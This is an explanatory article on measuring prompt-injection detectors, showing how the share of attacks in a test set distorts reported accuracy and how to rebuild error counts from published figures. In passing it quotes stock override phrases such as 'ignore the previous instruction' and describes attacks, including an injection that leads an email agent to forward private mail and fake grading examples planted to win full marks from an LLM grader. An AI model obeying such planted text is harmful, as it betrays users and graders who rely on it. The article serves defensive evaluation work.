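# How the share of attacks in a prompt-injection test set affects reported accuracy

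## Prompt-injection detectors and the four outcomes of a test

Prompt injection is an attack on software that uses a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The attacker writes text that will end up in the model's input, intending it to replace the instructions already there. A prompt-injection detector is a classifier, often a much smaller model, that labels an input as an injection or as benign. Developers test detectors on collections of benign and injected prompts and often report accuracy, the share of prompts that the detector labels correctly. Accuracy depends on both the detector and the share of prompts that are attacks, and whoever assembles the collection chooses that share.

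### How an injection works

Prompt injection is possible because of the way applications combine their inputs. *PromptShield* (Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an application that summarises text. The developer writes a fixed prompt telling the model to summarise the passage that follows. For each request, the application adds a passage to the end of this prompt and sends the whole string to the model. If the passage is the Declaration of Independence, the model returns a summary of it. If the passage also contains a sentence telling the model to ignore the previous instruction and output "Injected", the model may return only that word. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), likewise defines prompt injection as an attack that exploits the joining of untrusted input to a prompt written by a more trusted party, such as the application's designer.

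In a direct injection, the attacker is the user. IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* gives the example of a translation app. Instead of text to translate, the user types an instruction to ignore the directions above and give "Haha pwned!!" as the translation.

In an indirect injection, the attacker is a third party who never uses the application but plants text in something the model reads on the user's behalf. NIST gives the example of a model built into an email program, which an injection could prompt to forward certain emails to an inbox the attacker controls. The user has done nothing wrong and is often the victim.

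Jailbreaking is an attack in which a user tries to get a model past the restrictions on its own output, such as its refusals. Unlike prompt injection, it need not subvert an application's prompt. Many test sets and detectors combine the two. For example, Prompt Guard 2, described in Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, labels both "malicious". A detection rate for "attacks" may therefore cover both kinds.

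### Where a detector sits and what a flag does

The simplest place for a detector is in front of the model. Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, call this arrangement a gateway. The detector receives every untrusted input first, blocks what it classifies as an injection, and forwards the rest unchanged. Their detector does not receive the model's response or keep a record of earlier requests, so it must judge each input on its own. Either the application's developer or the model's provider can run such a gateway. Jacob and colleagues consider the provider's job harder because its detector must also let through ordinary chatbot conversation, where users have little reason to attack themselves.

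The other common place for a detector is between a tool and an agent. An agent is an LLM that carries out a task by calling tools, such as an email search, a calendar lookup or a web browser, and adds each tool's output to its context before deciding on the next step. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) describes a detector that screens each output before the agent receives it. An attacker might have written part of an output, such as the description of a calendar event or a review on a booking site. When the detector flags an output, the system either drops it or stops the task and asks a person.

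Microsoft's Prompt Shields service can scan the user's input or a tool's response, and the customer chooses whether a detection blocks the text or only adds an annotation. In annotation mode, a false alarm leaves a log entry without interrupting anyone. Timing also limits how a detection can be used. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) points out that a score available before the model starts writing can be used to block or quarantine the prompt, while a score that depends on the model's response can be used only for monitoring or delayed intervention.

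A detector can therefore fail in two ways, which harm different people. When it misses an injection, the text reaches the model. The model may not follow the injected instruction, but Shire and Kim count the attack as a success once the detector lets it through. This convention is sensible for testing a detector on its own, since what happens afterwards depends on the model and the application. When the detector flags a benign input, a legitimate request fails. A person whose chatbot refuses a question can sometimes rephrase it and get an answer, but a gateway that blocks the question never passes it to the model.

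### From a score to a decision

Detectors usually compute a score first and derive the yes-or-no label from it. The score commonly runs from 0 to 1, with higher values for text that looks more like an attack. In Meta's documentation for Prompt Guard, "Hello, world!" scores 0.001, and a text that begins by telling the model to ignore its previous instructions scores 1.000.

The detector flags any input that scores above a threshold and passes the rest. Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix*, a lesson from an introductory machine-learning course, explains this with a spam filter. Suppose one email scores 0.99 and another 0.51. With the threshold at 0.5, the filter sends both to the spam folder. With the threshold at 0.95, the same filter sends only the first.

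Raising a detector's threshold reduces false alarms but also makes the detector miss more attacks, and lowering the threshold does the opposite. Reducing both kinds of error at once requires scores that better separate attacks from harmless inputs.

Many detectors come with a default threshold of 0.5, which has no special standing. Google advises against it where one kind of error is worse than the other or where one class is much rarer, and both conditions are common in security work. Scores are also not dependable probabilities. Liu gives the example of a banking agent whose user asks it to update a password and pay a bill. The password tool returns a one-line message confirming the change, and PIGuard, a publicly available detector, scores that line 1.00. A system that drops flagged outputs would fail the user's task even though there was no attack, and no threshold below the very top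 of the scale would prevent this.

*Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) distinguishes between ranking quality and decision quality. Ranking quality is whether attacks tend to score higher than benign prompts across all thresholds, and decision quality is how good the allow-or-block decisions are at a fixed threshold. Accuracy and the other measures defined below describe decision quality, so their values can change with the threshold even when the detector and prompts stay the same.

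### The table of outcomes

To score a detector, a tester needs a true label for every prompt, and the definitions used by the people who label the test set affect the score. Jacob and colleagues call a query benign if it contains no injection, even if it is toxic or breaks the provider's rules in some other way. Under that definition, a detector that flags a toxic message has raised a false alarm, even if the operator might have wanted it flagged. According to *AlignSentinel* (2026), existing detectors typically classify any input that contains an instruction as malicious, which also causes false alarms because many harmless documents contain instructions.

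The tester also has to decide whether to count prompts, tool outputs or whole tasks. Liu counts a task as blocked if the detector flags any of its tool outputs, so a detector that rarely flags any given output can still block many tasks. With long texts, the tester also has to choose between counting segments and counting whole texts, because Prompt Guard takes in at most 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time, and Meta recommends splitting longer prompts into segments and scanning each one. In the following example, the unit is one prompt.

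Take an imaginary detector, A, and a test set of 1,000 prompts, of which 100 are attacks and 900 are benign. Every prompt has a true label and receives a decision, which makes four possible outcomes. Detector A's results look like this:

| | Attacks | Benign prompts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 39 caught (true positives, TP) | 9 false alarms (false positives, FP) | 48 |
| **Passed** | 61 missed (false negatives, FN) | 891 passed correctly (true negatives, TN) | 952 |
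| **Total** | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Statisticians call this a confusion matrix. "Positive" means only that the detector flagged the prompt, and "true" or "false" means it was right or wrong to do so. Some papers put the true labels in the rows and the decisions in the columns, while others do the reverse, so checking the headings first helps avoid misreading the numbers.

All the basic measures are ratios of the counts in this table.

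| Measure | What it is | Formula | Detector A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall, or true-positive rate (TPR) | Share of attacks that the detector flags | TP / (TP + FN) | 39 / 100 = 39% |
| Miss rate, or false-negative rate | Share of attacks that pass unflagged | FN / (TP + FN) | 61 / 100 = 61% |
| False-positive rate (FPR) | Share of benign prompts that the detector wrongly flags | FP / (FP + TN) | 9 / 900 = 1% |
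| Precision | Share of flagged prompts that really are attacks | TP / (TP + FP) | 39 / 48 ≈ 81% |
| Accuracy | Share of all prompts that the detector labels correctly | (TP + TN) / all | 930 / 1,000 = 93% |
| Test-set prevalence (π) | Share of test prompts that are attacks | (TP + FN) / all | 100 / 1,000 = 10% |

Recall and miss rate always add up to 100%, so either can be calculated from the other. Prevalence describes the test set rather than the detector, so it would be 10% for any detector run on these 1,000 prompts. The share of attacks in real use is called the base rate, and it may be very different from the prevalence.

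The false-positive rate is the share of benign prompts that a detector flags. Detector A flags nine of the 900 benign prompts, so its false-positive rate is 1%. Those nine false alarms are also about 19% of A's 48 flags. That share is 1 minus precision, though someone working through the alerts would probably call it the rate of false alarms.

### Measures within one class and measures that mix the two

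Recall and miss rate use only the attack column of the table, and the false-positive rate uses only the benign column. Precision and accuracy use both columns, so they depend on how many attacks and benign prompts the test set contains.

The effect shows up when detector A stays exactly as it is and only the test set changes. Suppose that A goes on catching 39% of attacks and flagging 1% of benign prompts, whatever their numbers:

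| Test set | Prevalence | Recall | FPR | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 attacks, 900 benign | 50% | 39% | 1% | 97.5% | 69% |
| 100 attacks, 900 benign | 10% | 39% | 1% | 81% | 93% |
| 100 attacks, 9,900 benign | 1% | 39% | 1% | 28% | 98.4% |

All three rows describe the same detector, A. As attacks become rarer in the test, its accuracy rises steadily from 69% to 98.4%, while its precision falls steadily by an even larger amount. The two measures that are each calculated within one class stay the same.

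Accuracy behaves this way because it is a weighted average. The detector gets a certain share of the attacks right, which is its recall, and a certain share of the benign prompts right, which is 1 minus its false-positive rate. Prevalence supplies the weights:

accuracy = π × recall + (1 − π) × (1 − FPR)

For A on the original test, this gives 0.10 × 0.39 + 0.90 × 0.99 = 0.93. Benign prompts, on which A is nearly perfect, make up nine tenths of the test, so A's poor performance on attacks has little effect on its accuracy. If a detector did better on attacks than on benign prompts, its accuracy would instead fall as attacks became rarer. Because the formula combines two rates, different pairs of rates can produce the same accuracy. A second imaginary detector, B, also scores 93% on these 1,000 prompts, but it misses far fewer attacks and raises more false alarms.

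Precision has no such simple form, but the counts show why it changes. In the last row of the table, A still catches 39 attacks, but there are eleven times as many benign prompts. The same 1% false-alarm rate therefore produces 99 false alarms instead of nine, so most of the flagged prompts are benign.

Recall and the false-positive rate stay the same in the example only because the added prompts were of the same kind as the old ones. Hard negatives are harmless texts that resemble attacks, such as a student's question about how prompt injection works. If a tester added them to the benign half, A would probably flag more than 1% of them, and its false-positive rate would rise. Recall would also change if the new attacks were easier or harder to spot than the old ones. Because each rate is measured within one class, the ratio of attacks to benign prompts doesn't affect it, but the choice of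 prompts in that class does.

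## What a 93% accuracy figure says about missed attacks

Detectors A and B each label 930 of the same 1,000 prompts correctly, so both have an accuracy of 93%. But A misses 61 of the 100 attacks, while B misses 10. Readers can't tell the two detectors apart from accuracy alone. If they also know what share of the test prompts were attacks, they can work out the most attacks the detector could have missed. One or two more published figures are usually enough to calculate the rates of both missed attacks and false alarms.

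### The lowest recall that an accuracy figure allows

Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Performance metrics in machine learning*, describe accuracy as a prevalence-weighted mean of two rates, recall and the share of benign prompts that the detector passes:

accuracy = π × recall + (1 − π) × (1 − FPR)

Accuracy therefore lies between the two rates. If a detector's recall is below its accuracy, as A's is, the share of benign prompts it lets through must be above its accuracy.

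Someone who knows accuracy and π still has one equation with two unknowns, recall and FPR. But the false-positive rate can't be lower than zero, and this limits how low recall can be. In the worst case there are no false alarms and every error is a missed attack. Setting FPR to zero and solving for recall gives

lowest recall = (accuracy − (1 − π)) / π

A detector that scores 93% on 1,000 prompts makes 70 errors. If 500 of the prompts are attacks and all 70 errors are missed attacks, the detector still catches 430 of the 500, or 86%. If only 100 are attacks, it may catch as few as 30. If 70 or fewer are attacks, it may catch none.

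The limit on false alarms comes from the opposite assumption, that the detector catches every attack and all its errors are false alarms:

highest FPR = (1 − accuracy) / (1 − π)

For a score of 93%, the limits are:

| Share of attacks in the test set | Attacks in 1,000 prompts | Lowest possible recall | Highest possible FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 900 | 92% | 70% |
| 50% | 500 | 86% | 14% |
| 20% | 200 | 65% | 8.8% |
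| 10% | 100 | 30% | 7.8% |
| 7% | 70 | 0% | 7.5% |
| 5% | 50 | 0% | 7.4% |

No detector can reach both limits in the same row, because each of the 70 errors is either a miss or a false alarm. In the bottom row, a detector could miss all 50 attacks, raise 20 false alarms, and still score 93%.

Rounding widens the limits slightly. A published 93% may be rounded from anything between 92.5% and 93.5%, and at 92.5% the lowest possible recall on a set with 10% attacks is 25% rather than 30%.

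The formula can be rearranged to give the accuracy that guarantees a certain recall. A detector is guaranteed to catch at least 90% of attacks only if its accuracy is at least 95% when half the prompts are attacks, 99% when a tenth are, and 99.9% when one in a hundred is. Few published scores are that high, so readers will nearly always need the recall itself when a test set has few attacks.

### Test sets made mostly of attacks

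When most of the test prompts are attacks, accuracy mostly reflects recall and depends very little on false alarms. If 90% of the prompts are attacks, a detector with 93% accuracy must catch at least 92% of them, but it could still flag 70% of benign prompts, which would make an application that blocks flagged requests close to useless.

A real detector's false-positive rate can come close to the maximum that its accuracy allows. Gulati (2024), in *Building Prompt Injection Detector with Text Embeddings and LogisticRegression*, trained a simple classifier and tested it on 2,494 injected queries and 709 harmless ones. Its accuracy was 88%. The classifier caught 98% of the injected queries, which raised its accuracy, but it also flagged 47% of the harmless ones. With that mix of queries, the highest false-positive rate possible at 88% accuracy is 54%.

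Some research datasets are far more lopsided. Hashmi, Patel and Yin (2026) list the sizes of several they used in *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling*. Their version of BIPIA, a set of indirect injections, has 175,000 attacks and 1,200 benign examples, so a program that flagged everything would score 99.3%. They also used a set from NVIDIA with 1,272 attacks and no benign examples, on which accuracy is the same as recall. Another set, NotInject, has 339 benign examples and no attacks, so accuracy on it is 1 minus the false-positive rate and doesn't measure the ability to detect attacks.

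### Two detectors with 70 errors each

When attacks make up 10% of the test set and accuracy is 93%, recall can be anywhere from 30% to 100%. Detector A is near the bottom of that range and detector B is near the top.

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks missed, of 100 | 61 | 10 |
| False alarms, of 900 benign prompts | 9 | 60 |
| Total errors | 70 | 70 |
| Recall | 39% | 90% |
| FPR | 1% | 6.7% |
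| Precision | 81% | 60% |
| Accuracy with 50% attacks | 69% | 92% |
| Accuracy with 10% attacks | 93% | 93% |
| Accuracy with 1% attacks | 98.4% | 93.3% |

A and B score the same only because attacks make up 10% of the test set. B catches 51 more attacks than A but raises 51 more false alarms, and accuracy counts a missed attack and a false alarm as one error each. If both detectors kept their rates, B would score higher with a larger share of attacks and A would score higher with a smaller one. The tester can therefore decide which detector scores higher by choosing the share of attacks.

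Accuracy also gives every error the same weight, which is hard to defend for most applications. In an email agent, one of A's 61 misses might let an attacker make the agent forward private messages, while one of B's 60 false alarms might make a user open a message by hand. In a public chatbot with no tools or private data, a missed injection may do little harm, and blocking legitimate requests may matter more.

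A production classifier provides a case similar to A's. For *LLMail-Inject*, Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025) ran a public contest in which people attacked a simulated email assistant, and later replayed the attacks against several detectors. One was a Microsoft text classifier, with a threshold at which it flagged none of their harmless synthetic emails. The older version of this classifier had a recall of 42.5% on the 3,688 second-phase attacks that had made the assistant call its email tool. On a test set of 100 such attacks and 900 such harmless emails, it would be expected to have an accuracy of about 94% while missing 57 or 58 attacks.

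### The always-benign baseline

The simplest possible detector labels every prompt benign. It catches no attacks, and its accuracy is 1 − π, the share of benign prompts in the test set. It scores 90% on the 1,000 prompts used for A and B, and it would score 93% if 7% of the prompts were attacks.

The formula for the lowest possible recall already includes this baseline, since it divides the detector's lead over the baseline by the share of attacks. A and B lead by only 3 points, or 30 prompts in 1,000, so a 93% score on this set guarantees only that each detector caught at least 30 attacks.

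The lead has another simple meaning. Compared with the baseline, a detector gains one correct label for each attack that it catches and loses one for each false alarm:

correct labels gained over the baseline = attacks caught − false alarms

For A this is 39 − 9 = 30, and for B it is 90 − 60 = 30. A detector beats the baseline only if it catches more attacks than it raises false alarms, so its precision must be above 50%. When attacks are rare, even a useful detector may not reach that precision.

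The classic case comes from weather forecasting. In 1884 John Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, published the results of an experiment in forecasting tornadoes. From March to May, usually twice a day, he had forecast whether conditions were favourable for tornadoes in each of 18 districts of the central and eastern United States. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, adds up the results:

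| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tornado forecast** | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| **No tornado forecast** | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| **Total** | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley was right 2,708 times out of 2,803, or 96.6%. Two months later, G. K. Gilbert pointed out in the same journal that someone who forecast "no tornado" every time would have been right 2,752 times, or 98.2%. Gilbert called it a "serious fallacy" to treat "tornado" and "no tornado" forecasts as equally difficult when tornadoes were rare.

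Finley scored below the baseline because his 72 false alarms outnumbered his 28 hits, leaving him with 44 fewer correct forecasts. His warnings were still informative, since a tornado followed 28% of them and fewer than 1% of his all-clears. His accuracy did not reflect this or the 23 of 51 tornadoes he missed. Beating the baseline is therefore a poor test of whether a detector is useful, but comparing accuracy with the baseline does show how much of the figure comes from the mix alone.

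### Two cases from prompt-injection research

Fully successful attacks in the email contest run by Abdelnabi and colleagues were even rarer than Finley's tornadoes. The contest had 839 participants and two phases. To succeed fully, an email had to reach the assistant's model, get past the defences and make the assistant send a message with exactly the right address and content. According to Hashmi and colleagues, 0.814% of the 370,724 submissions in the first phase did so, and 0.337% of the 90,916 in the second. A program that always predicted failure would therefore be 99.2% accurate on the first phase and 99.7% accurate on the second.

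Hashmi and colleagues also conclude that high accuracy is easy to reach on these data, while good recall and precision are hard. They trained a classifier on the first phase to predict full success and tested it on the second. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.000. A classifier with no correct positive predictions could still be up to 99.7% accurate on the second phase.

In this example, only successful attacks count as positives, and they are rare. Participants wrote the submissions to attack the assistant, so if a tester labelled the same emails by intent, almost all of them would be attacks. Always answering "benign" would then score close to 0%, and always answering "attack" would score close to 100%. To work out the prevalence, a reader needs to know what counts as a positive example as well as how many examples there are.

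The other case is from Li, Filippov and colleagues (2026), who in *Important You should give me full credits!* studied injections that students add to their answers to get higher marks from an LLM grader. They tested several detectors on mixtures of attacked and ordinary answers. One of the attacks put 32 invented grading examples before the student's answer, each with full marks regardless of quality. Llama Guard, a Meta model that screens conversations for unsafe content, caught none of these attacks. With GPT-5 mini as the grader, its accuracy was still about 66.7% on all four sets of questions.

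With a different grader, Llama-3.1-8B, the scores for the same kind of attack varied widely:

| Questions | Llama Guard's accuracy | Llama Guard's recall | Largest possible share of attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | 66.6% | 0% | 33.4% |
| Essays | 81.3% | 0% | 18.7% |
| Chemistry | 69.0% | 0% | 31.0% |
| School science | 87.3% | 0% | 12.7% |

The last column follows from the accuracy. A detector that catches nothing gets every attack wrong, so the share of attacks in the test set is at most 1 minus its accuracy, and exactly that if it raised no false alarms. Llama Guard caught no attacks in either set of questions, but it scored 87.3% on the science questions and 66.6% on the questions about artificial intelligence.

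Accuracy can rise while recall falls when the share of attacks in the test set changes. Li and colleagues report that another detector, OSS-Guard, averaged 52.6% accuracy and 6.5% recall on attacks that an LLM had refined automatically. On the invented grading examples, its accuracy rose to 69.8% while its recall fell to 3.3%. Most of the automatically refined attacks were in test sets split roughly evenly between attacks and harmless inputs, whereas the grading examples usually made up a third of the set or less. A reader comparing only accuracy would think OSS-Guard handled the grading examples better, although it caught about half as large a share of them.

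### Recovering the errors from a partial report

Papers and product pages often leave out the table of outcomes but give enough figures to rebuild it. The calculation depends on what accompanies the accuracy:

| Known besides accuracy | What to calculate | Result for detector B |
|---|---|---|
| π only | The limits on recall and FPR | Recall at least 30%, FPR at most 7.8% |
| π and recall | FPR = (1 − accuracy − π × miss rate) / (1 − π) | 6.7% |
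| Recall and FPR | π = (accuracy − (1 − FPR)) / (recall − (1 − FPR)) | 10% |
| Recall and precision | π = (1 − accuracy) / (1 − 2 × recall + recall / precision) | 10% |

The last formula is the least obvious and probably the most useful, since many reports give accuracy, precision and recall but not the share of prompts that were attacks. It comes from adding up the errors. As a share of the whole set, missed attacks are π × (1 − recall). Caught attacks are π × recall, and dividing this by precision gives all flagged prompts, so false alarms are π × recall / precision − π × recall. Missed attacks and false alarms add up to 1 − accuracy, and solving for π gives the formula.

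For B, with 93% accuracy, 60% precision and 90% recall, the denominator is 1 − 1.8 + 1.5 = 0.7, so the share of attacks is 0.07 / 0.7 = 10%. If the report also gives the total number of prompts as 1,000, we can work out the counts. There were 100 attacks, and B caught 90 of them. At 60% precision, 90 correct flags mean 150 flags in all, so 60 were false alarms and B correctly passed the other 840 benign prompts.

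The results of Li and colleagues offer a chance to try this on real figures. On the school science questions in the table above, PIGuard had an accuracy of 92.5%, a precision of 85.7% and a recall of 49.3%. The formula gives a prevalence of 12.7%. Llama Guard's accuracy implies the same 12.7% if it raised no false alarms, so the two calculations support each other. PIGuard's results can then be written out per 1,000 answers:

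| | Attacked answers | Ordinary answers |
|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | about 63 | about 10 |
| **Passed** | about 65 | about 862 |

PIGuard is a close real-world match for detector A. It flagged only about 1.2% of the ordinary answers and missed half of the attacks. Its accuracy was 92.5%, about 5 points above the always-benign baseline.

The same calculation can show when two accuracy figures shouldn't be compared. For OSS-Guard on these questions, in the table's "active" setting, Li and colleagues report an accuracy of 87.9%, a precision of 33.3% and a recall of 3.8%. Those figures imply that about 11.7% of the answers were attacks, and rounding can't explain the difference from 12.7%. Some answers may be missing from the OSS-Guard run, or one of the numbers may be wrong. Either way, OSS-Guard's 87.9% shouldn't be ranked against Llama Guard's 87.3%. If 11.7% of the answers were attacks,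 labelling everything benign would give an accuracy of 88.3%, slightly better than OSS-Guard's.

Researchers have made such checks systematic. In *The Prevalence of Errors in Machine Learning Experiments*, Shepperd, Guo and colleagues (2019) tried to rebuild the tables of outcomes behind 2,456 results from 49 papers on predicting software defects. They found that 262 results, about 11%, were inconsistent, and they couldn't check another 29% because the papers reported too little. This was a convenience sample from a different field, so the percentages may not apply to prompt injection, but the method does. In *Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems*, Fazekas and Kovács (2023) check whether any table with the stated numbers of positives and negatives could have produced the published scores, allowing for rounding. The software package *mlscorecheck*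 (2023) runs this check by going through the possible tables.

Rounding matters most when recall is close to the share of benign prompts that the detector passes. Detector B passes 93.3% of benign prompts and catches 90% of attacks. If a report rounded B's false-positive rate (FPR) from 6.7% to 7%, the formula that uses recall and FPR would give a prevalence of zero. The formula that uses precision is less sensitive to rounding here. For detector A, it gives a prevalence between about 9% and 11% when all three figures are rounded to whole percentages.

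Both formulas also need figures from a single table of outcomes. Many papers average precision and recall over several test sets, and those averages may not match any one table. Baygin and colleagues show that a consistency test can wrongly reject averaged scores if it treats them as coming from one pooled set. If a detector caught no attacks, as happened with Llama Guard, its precision is zero or undefined and the formula can't be used. Accuracy then gives only the upper limit on prevalence.

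### When "recall" is accuracy under another name

A figure reported as recall may actually be the accuracy. Scoring software can calculate recall separately for each class, with the "recall" of the benign class being the share of benign prompts passed. It can then combine the two into a "weighted average", weighting each by the number of examples in its class. This average equals the accuracy, so for A it is 93%. The documentation for *recall_score*, a function in the widely used Python library scikit-learn, states: "Weighted recall is equal to accuracy."

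A reader who saw "recall: 93%" for detector A would expect about 7 attacks in 100 to get through, but 61 do. In the full report that Gulati's blog post prints for its classifier, recall is 98% for injected queries and 53% for good ones, while the weighted average and the accuracy are both 88%. The weighted figure understates how many attacks the classifier catches and does not show the false alarms.

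A "micro" average over both classes also equals accuracy when each prompt has exactly one label. A "macro" average gives the two classes equal weight whatever their sizes, so for A it is 69%. That figure doesn't depend on the share of attacks in the test set, but it still isn't the share of attacks caught.

The usual warning sign is a recall that matches the accuracy to the last printed digit. The two can match legitimately, either because the detector does equally well on attacks and benign prompts or because the test set contains only attacks. A reader can check by finding the report's row for the attack class alone or by counting the missed attacks.

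## How test sets get their mix of benign and injected prompts

The share of attacks in prompt-injection test sets ranges from none to all. Liu built three of the sets in the table below to test detectors inside agents, and Shire and Kim built PIDS-Bench. Li and a different Liu (2024) introduced NotInject in *InjecGuard* and listed the prompts they took from a collection by the company deepset. The security company HiddenLayer reviewed public collections, including one from the company Qualifire, in *Evaluating Prompt Injection Datasets* (2025). Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) pooled four collections into one test of 47,611 prompts in *From Detection to Decision*.

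The last two columns give the accuracy of the always-benign baseline and of its opposite, which labels every prompt an attack.

| Test set | Attacks | Benign | Always-benign accuracy | Always-attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NotInject | 0 | 339 | 100% | 0% |
| τ-bench replay | 584 | 1,533 | 72.4% | 27.6% |
| deepset (546 prompts) | 203 | 343 | 62.8% | 37.2% |
| Qualifire | about 2,000 | about 3,000 | 60% | 40% |
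| AgentDojo replay | 432 | 585 | 57.5% | 42.5% |
| PIDS-Bench test split | 2,070 | 1,848 | 47.2% | 52.8% |
| BIPIA, as used in agent tests | 2,435 | 1,200 | 33.0% | 67.0% |
| Pooled set | 41,981 | 5,630 | 11.8% | 88.2% |
| BIPIA, as used in the pooled set | 36,075 | 53 | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| Tensor Trust, as used in the pooled set | 526 | 0 | 0% | 100% |

With the same error rates as before, detector A would be 99% accurate on a set with NotInject's mix, 46% on one with the pooled set's mix, and 39% on one with only attacks.

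### How one benchmark produces several mixes

BIPIA appears twice in the table because it is a kit for making test prompts. It supplies clean texts, such as emails and tables, and a separate list of attack strings, which each tester combines. Liu inserted four randomly drawn attack strings, one at a time, into each of 1,200 clean texts, but the main results use only attacks from the half of the list that BIPIA reserves for testing. That left about two injected texts for each clean one, compared with nearly 146 in the version used by Hashmi and colleagues and about 680 in the one used by Lan and colleagues. A detector that always answers "attack" is therefore 67.0% accurate on Liu's version, 99.3% on Hashmi's and 99.9% on Lan's.

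In the AgentDojo replay, the layout of a simulated environment determined the mix. AgentDojo is a collection of tasks for agents, each with the sequence of tool calls that solves it. Liu ran these calls without an LLM and recorded 339 harmless outputs, then planted an attack in every place where an outsider could write and ran the calls again. Outputs that changed counted as injected, and the rest counted as benign. Three attack templates gave 432 injected and 585 benign outputs, or 144 and 195 per template, which add up to the original 339. Five other templates gave 720 and 975, again 144 and 195 per template. The share of attacks was 42.5% both times because that is the share of outputs containing text that an outsider could have written. The counts also suggest that the 585 benign outputs are 195 texts, each counted three times.

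τ-bench, a similar collection of customer-service tasks, has no places for an attacker to write. Liu added one by appending attacks to product names, and tried eight attacks on each retail task that looked up a product. Four attacks per task would have produced about half as many injected outputs and lowered the share of attacks from 27.6% to about 16%.

The labels also affect the mix. HiddenLayer describes a collection of 60,000 prompts with three labels: benign, injection and harmful request. Its share of attacks depends on whether a tester counts a plain request for something harmful as an attack. Another collection has 535,000 prompts, half of them labeled benign, but HiddenLayer found that the benign half contained prompts that weren't consistently acceptable, so the true split may not be even.

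### The case for an even mix

Many builders aim for roughly equal numbers of benign and injected prompts, partly because of how models are trained. If only a few training examples are attacks, a model can get most examples right by labelling nearly everything benign, so developers often balance the classes. Shire and Kim used class-balanced sampling to assemble 35,000 prompts, then split them into sets for training, choosing thresholds and testing. The training and test sets both contain 53% attacks.

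Ordinary prompts are much easier to find than attacks, so people building a test set may have to generate attacks to balance the two. In the PIDS-Bench test split, GPT-4o mini produced 801 of the 2,070 attacks by rewriting existing ones. Shire and Kim caution that these prompts may vary less in wording than real attacks.

But training doesn't always require equal classes. A developer can give errors on the rarer class more weight, as Shire and Kim did for one of their detectors. Li and Liu trained theirs on 61,089 benign prompts and 15,666 injections, or about 20% attacks. Even when the training classes are equal, the test set can have a different mix.

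A better argument for an even test set is that it measures recall more precisely for the same amount of labelling. Suppose a tester can afford 1,000 prompts and wants to measure detector B, which catches 90% of attacks and flags 6.7% of benign prompts. The standard error, the typical distance between a measured rate and the true one, is √(p(1 − p)/n) for a rate p measured on n independent prompts:

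| Mix of the 1,000 prompts | Standard error of recall | Standard error of FPR |
|---|---|---|
| 100 attacks, 900 benign | 3.0 points | 0.8 points |
| 500 attacks, 500 benign | 1.3 points | 1.1 points |

Moving to an even split more than halves the uncertainty about recall but increases the uncertainty about false alarms by about a third. Many testers would accept that tradeoff, especially if missed attacks are their main concern.

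Accuracy is also easiest to interpret on an even set, where the two classes count equally and a detector that gives every prompt the same label scores 50%, whichever label it uses. An even mix is a sensible default for comparing detectors on a fixed budget, but precision on such a set will usually be far higher than in an application where attacks are rare.

### Sets made of one class

Attack-only sets often come from games and contests. In the online game Tensor Trust, for example, players produced more than 126,000 attacks while trying to break through one another's defences. Players of such games have little reason to submit ordinary requests, so a tester who wants benign prompts has to get them elsewhere and can choose how many to add.

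Contest entries also need checking before they count as attacks. HiddenLayer advises against using the 602,000 entries from HackAPrompt, another contest, because they have no labels and many were written only to make a model say "I have been PWNED". Some entries are harmless or irrelevant, so labeling them all as attacks lowers the measured recall of a detector that correctly passes the harmless ones.

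Builders make benign-only sets to measure false alarms. For NotInject, Li and Liu looked for words that are much more common in attacks than in ordinary prompts, such as "ignore". They had GPT-4o mini write harmless sentences containing one, two or three of these words, and kept 113 of each kind after checking them. PIDS-Bench has a similar set of 1,472 benign prompts.

To interpret a score on a test set with only one class, readers also need a score for the other class. Li and Liu found that Llama Guard 3 passed 99.7% of the benign sentences in NotInject but caught only 28% of attacks in other collections. The first version of Meta's Prompt Guard caught 97% of those attacks but passed fewer than 1% of the NotInject sentences. Li and Liu compare NotInject scores with the 50% expected from random guessing, but labelling everything benign would score 100%.

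The same problem affects attack-only sets that test disguises. PIDS-Bench includes 405 attacks rewritten with odd characters or spellings, but no harmless prompts disguised in the same way. A detector that flagged any strange-looking text would do well on it. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026) shows that a detector can flag harmless text far more often when it is disguised. Its detector flagged 1.6% of harmless Russian requests in normal form, but 26.2% when they were written in the wrong keyboard layout. The paper could report this only because its tests included disguised benign requests as well as disguised attacks.

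### What pooling does to an overall score

No single collection covers every kind of attack, so testers combine several. In the pool that Lan and colleagues built, BIPIA supplies 86% of the attacks and PIDS-Bench supplies 97% of the benign prompts. The pool's recall therefore mostly measures how well a detector catches text planted in emails, tables and other documents, while its false-positive rate mostly measures errors on the chatbot prompts and other texts in PIDS-Bench. NotInject contributes only 89 of the 5,630 benign prompts, so flagging all 89 instead of none would raise the pool's false-positive rate by only 1.6 points. Lan and colleagues warn that pooled figures can hide such effects, and also report results for the separate collections.

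Averaging the scores of separate sets keeps one huge collection from dominating the result, but it creates a new mix of benign and injected prompts. Li and Liu rank detectors by the mean of three accuracies: one on NotInject, one on other benign prompts and one on attacks. Two of the three use only benign prompts, so a detector that labels everything benign would average 66.7%. Five of the nine systems they compared scored lower, including ProtectAI's second detector, which Li and Liu treat as the best earlier open-source model. It averaged 63.8% even though it caught 48.6% of attacks and the always-benign detector would have caught none.

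Oblakov and colleagues use a more complex average with the opposite bias. They tested 35 detectors on nineteen groups of datasets and combined the group scores with a geometric mean, which multiplies the nineteen scores and takes the nineteenth root. Seven of the groups contain no benign prompts, so their scores measure only recall, and false alarms don't lower them.

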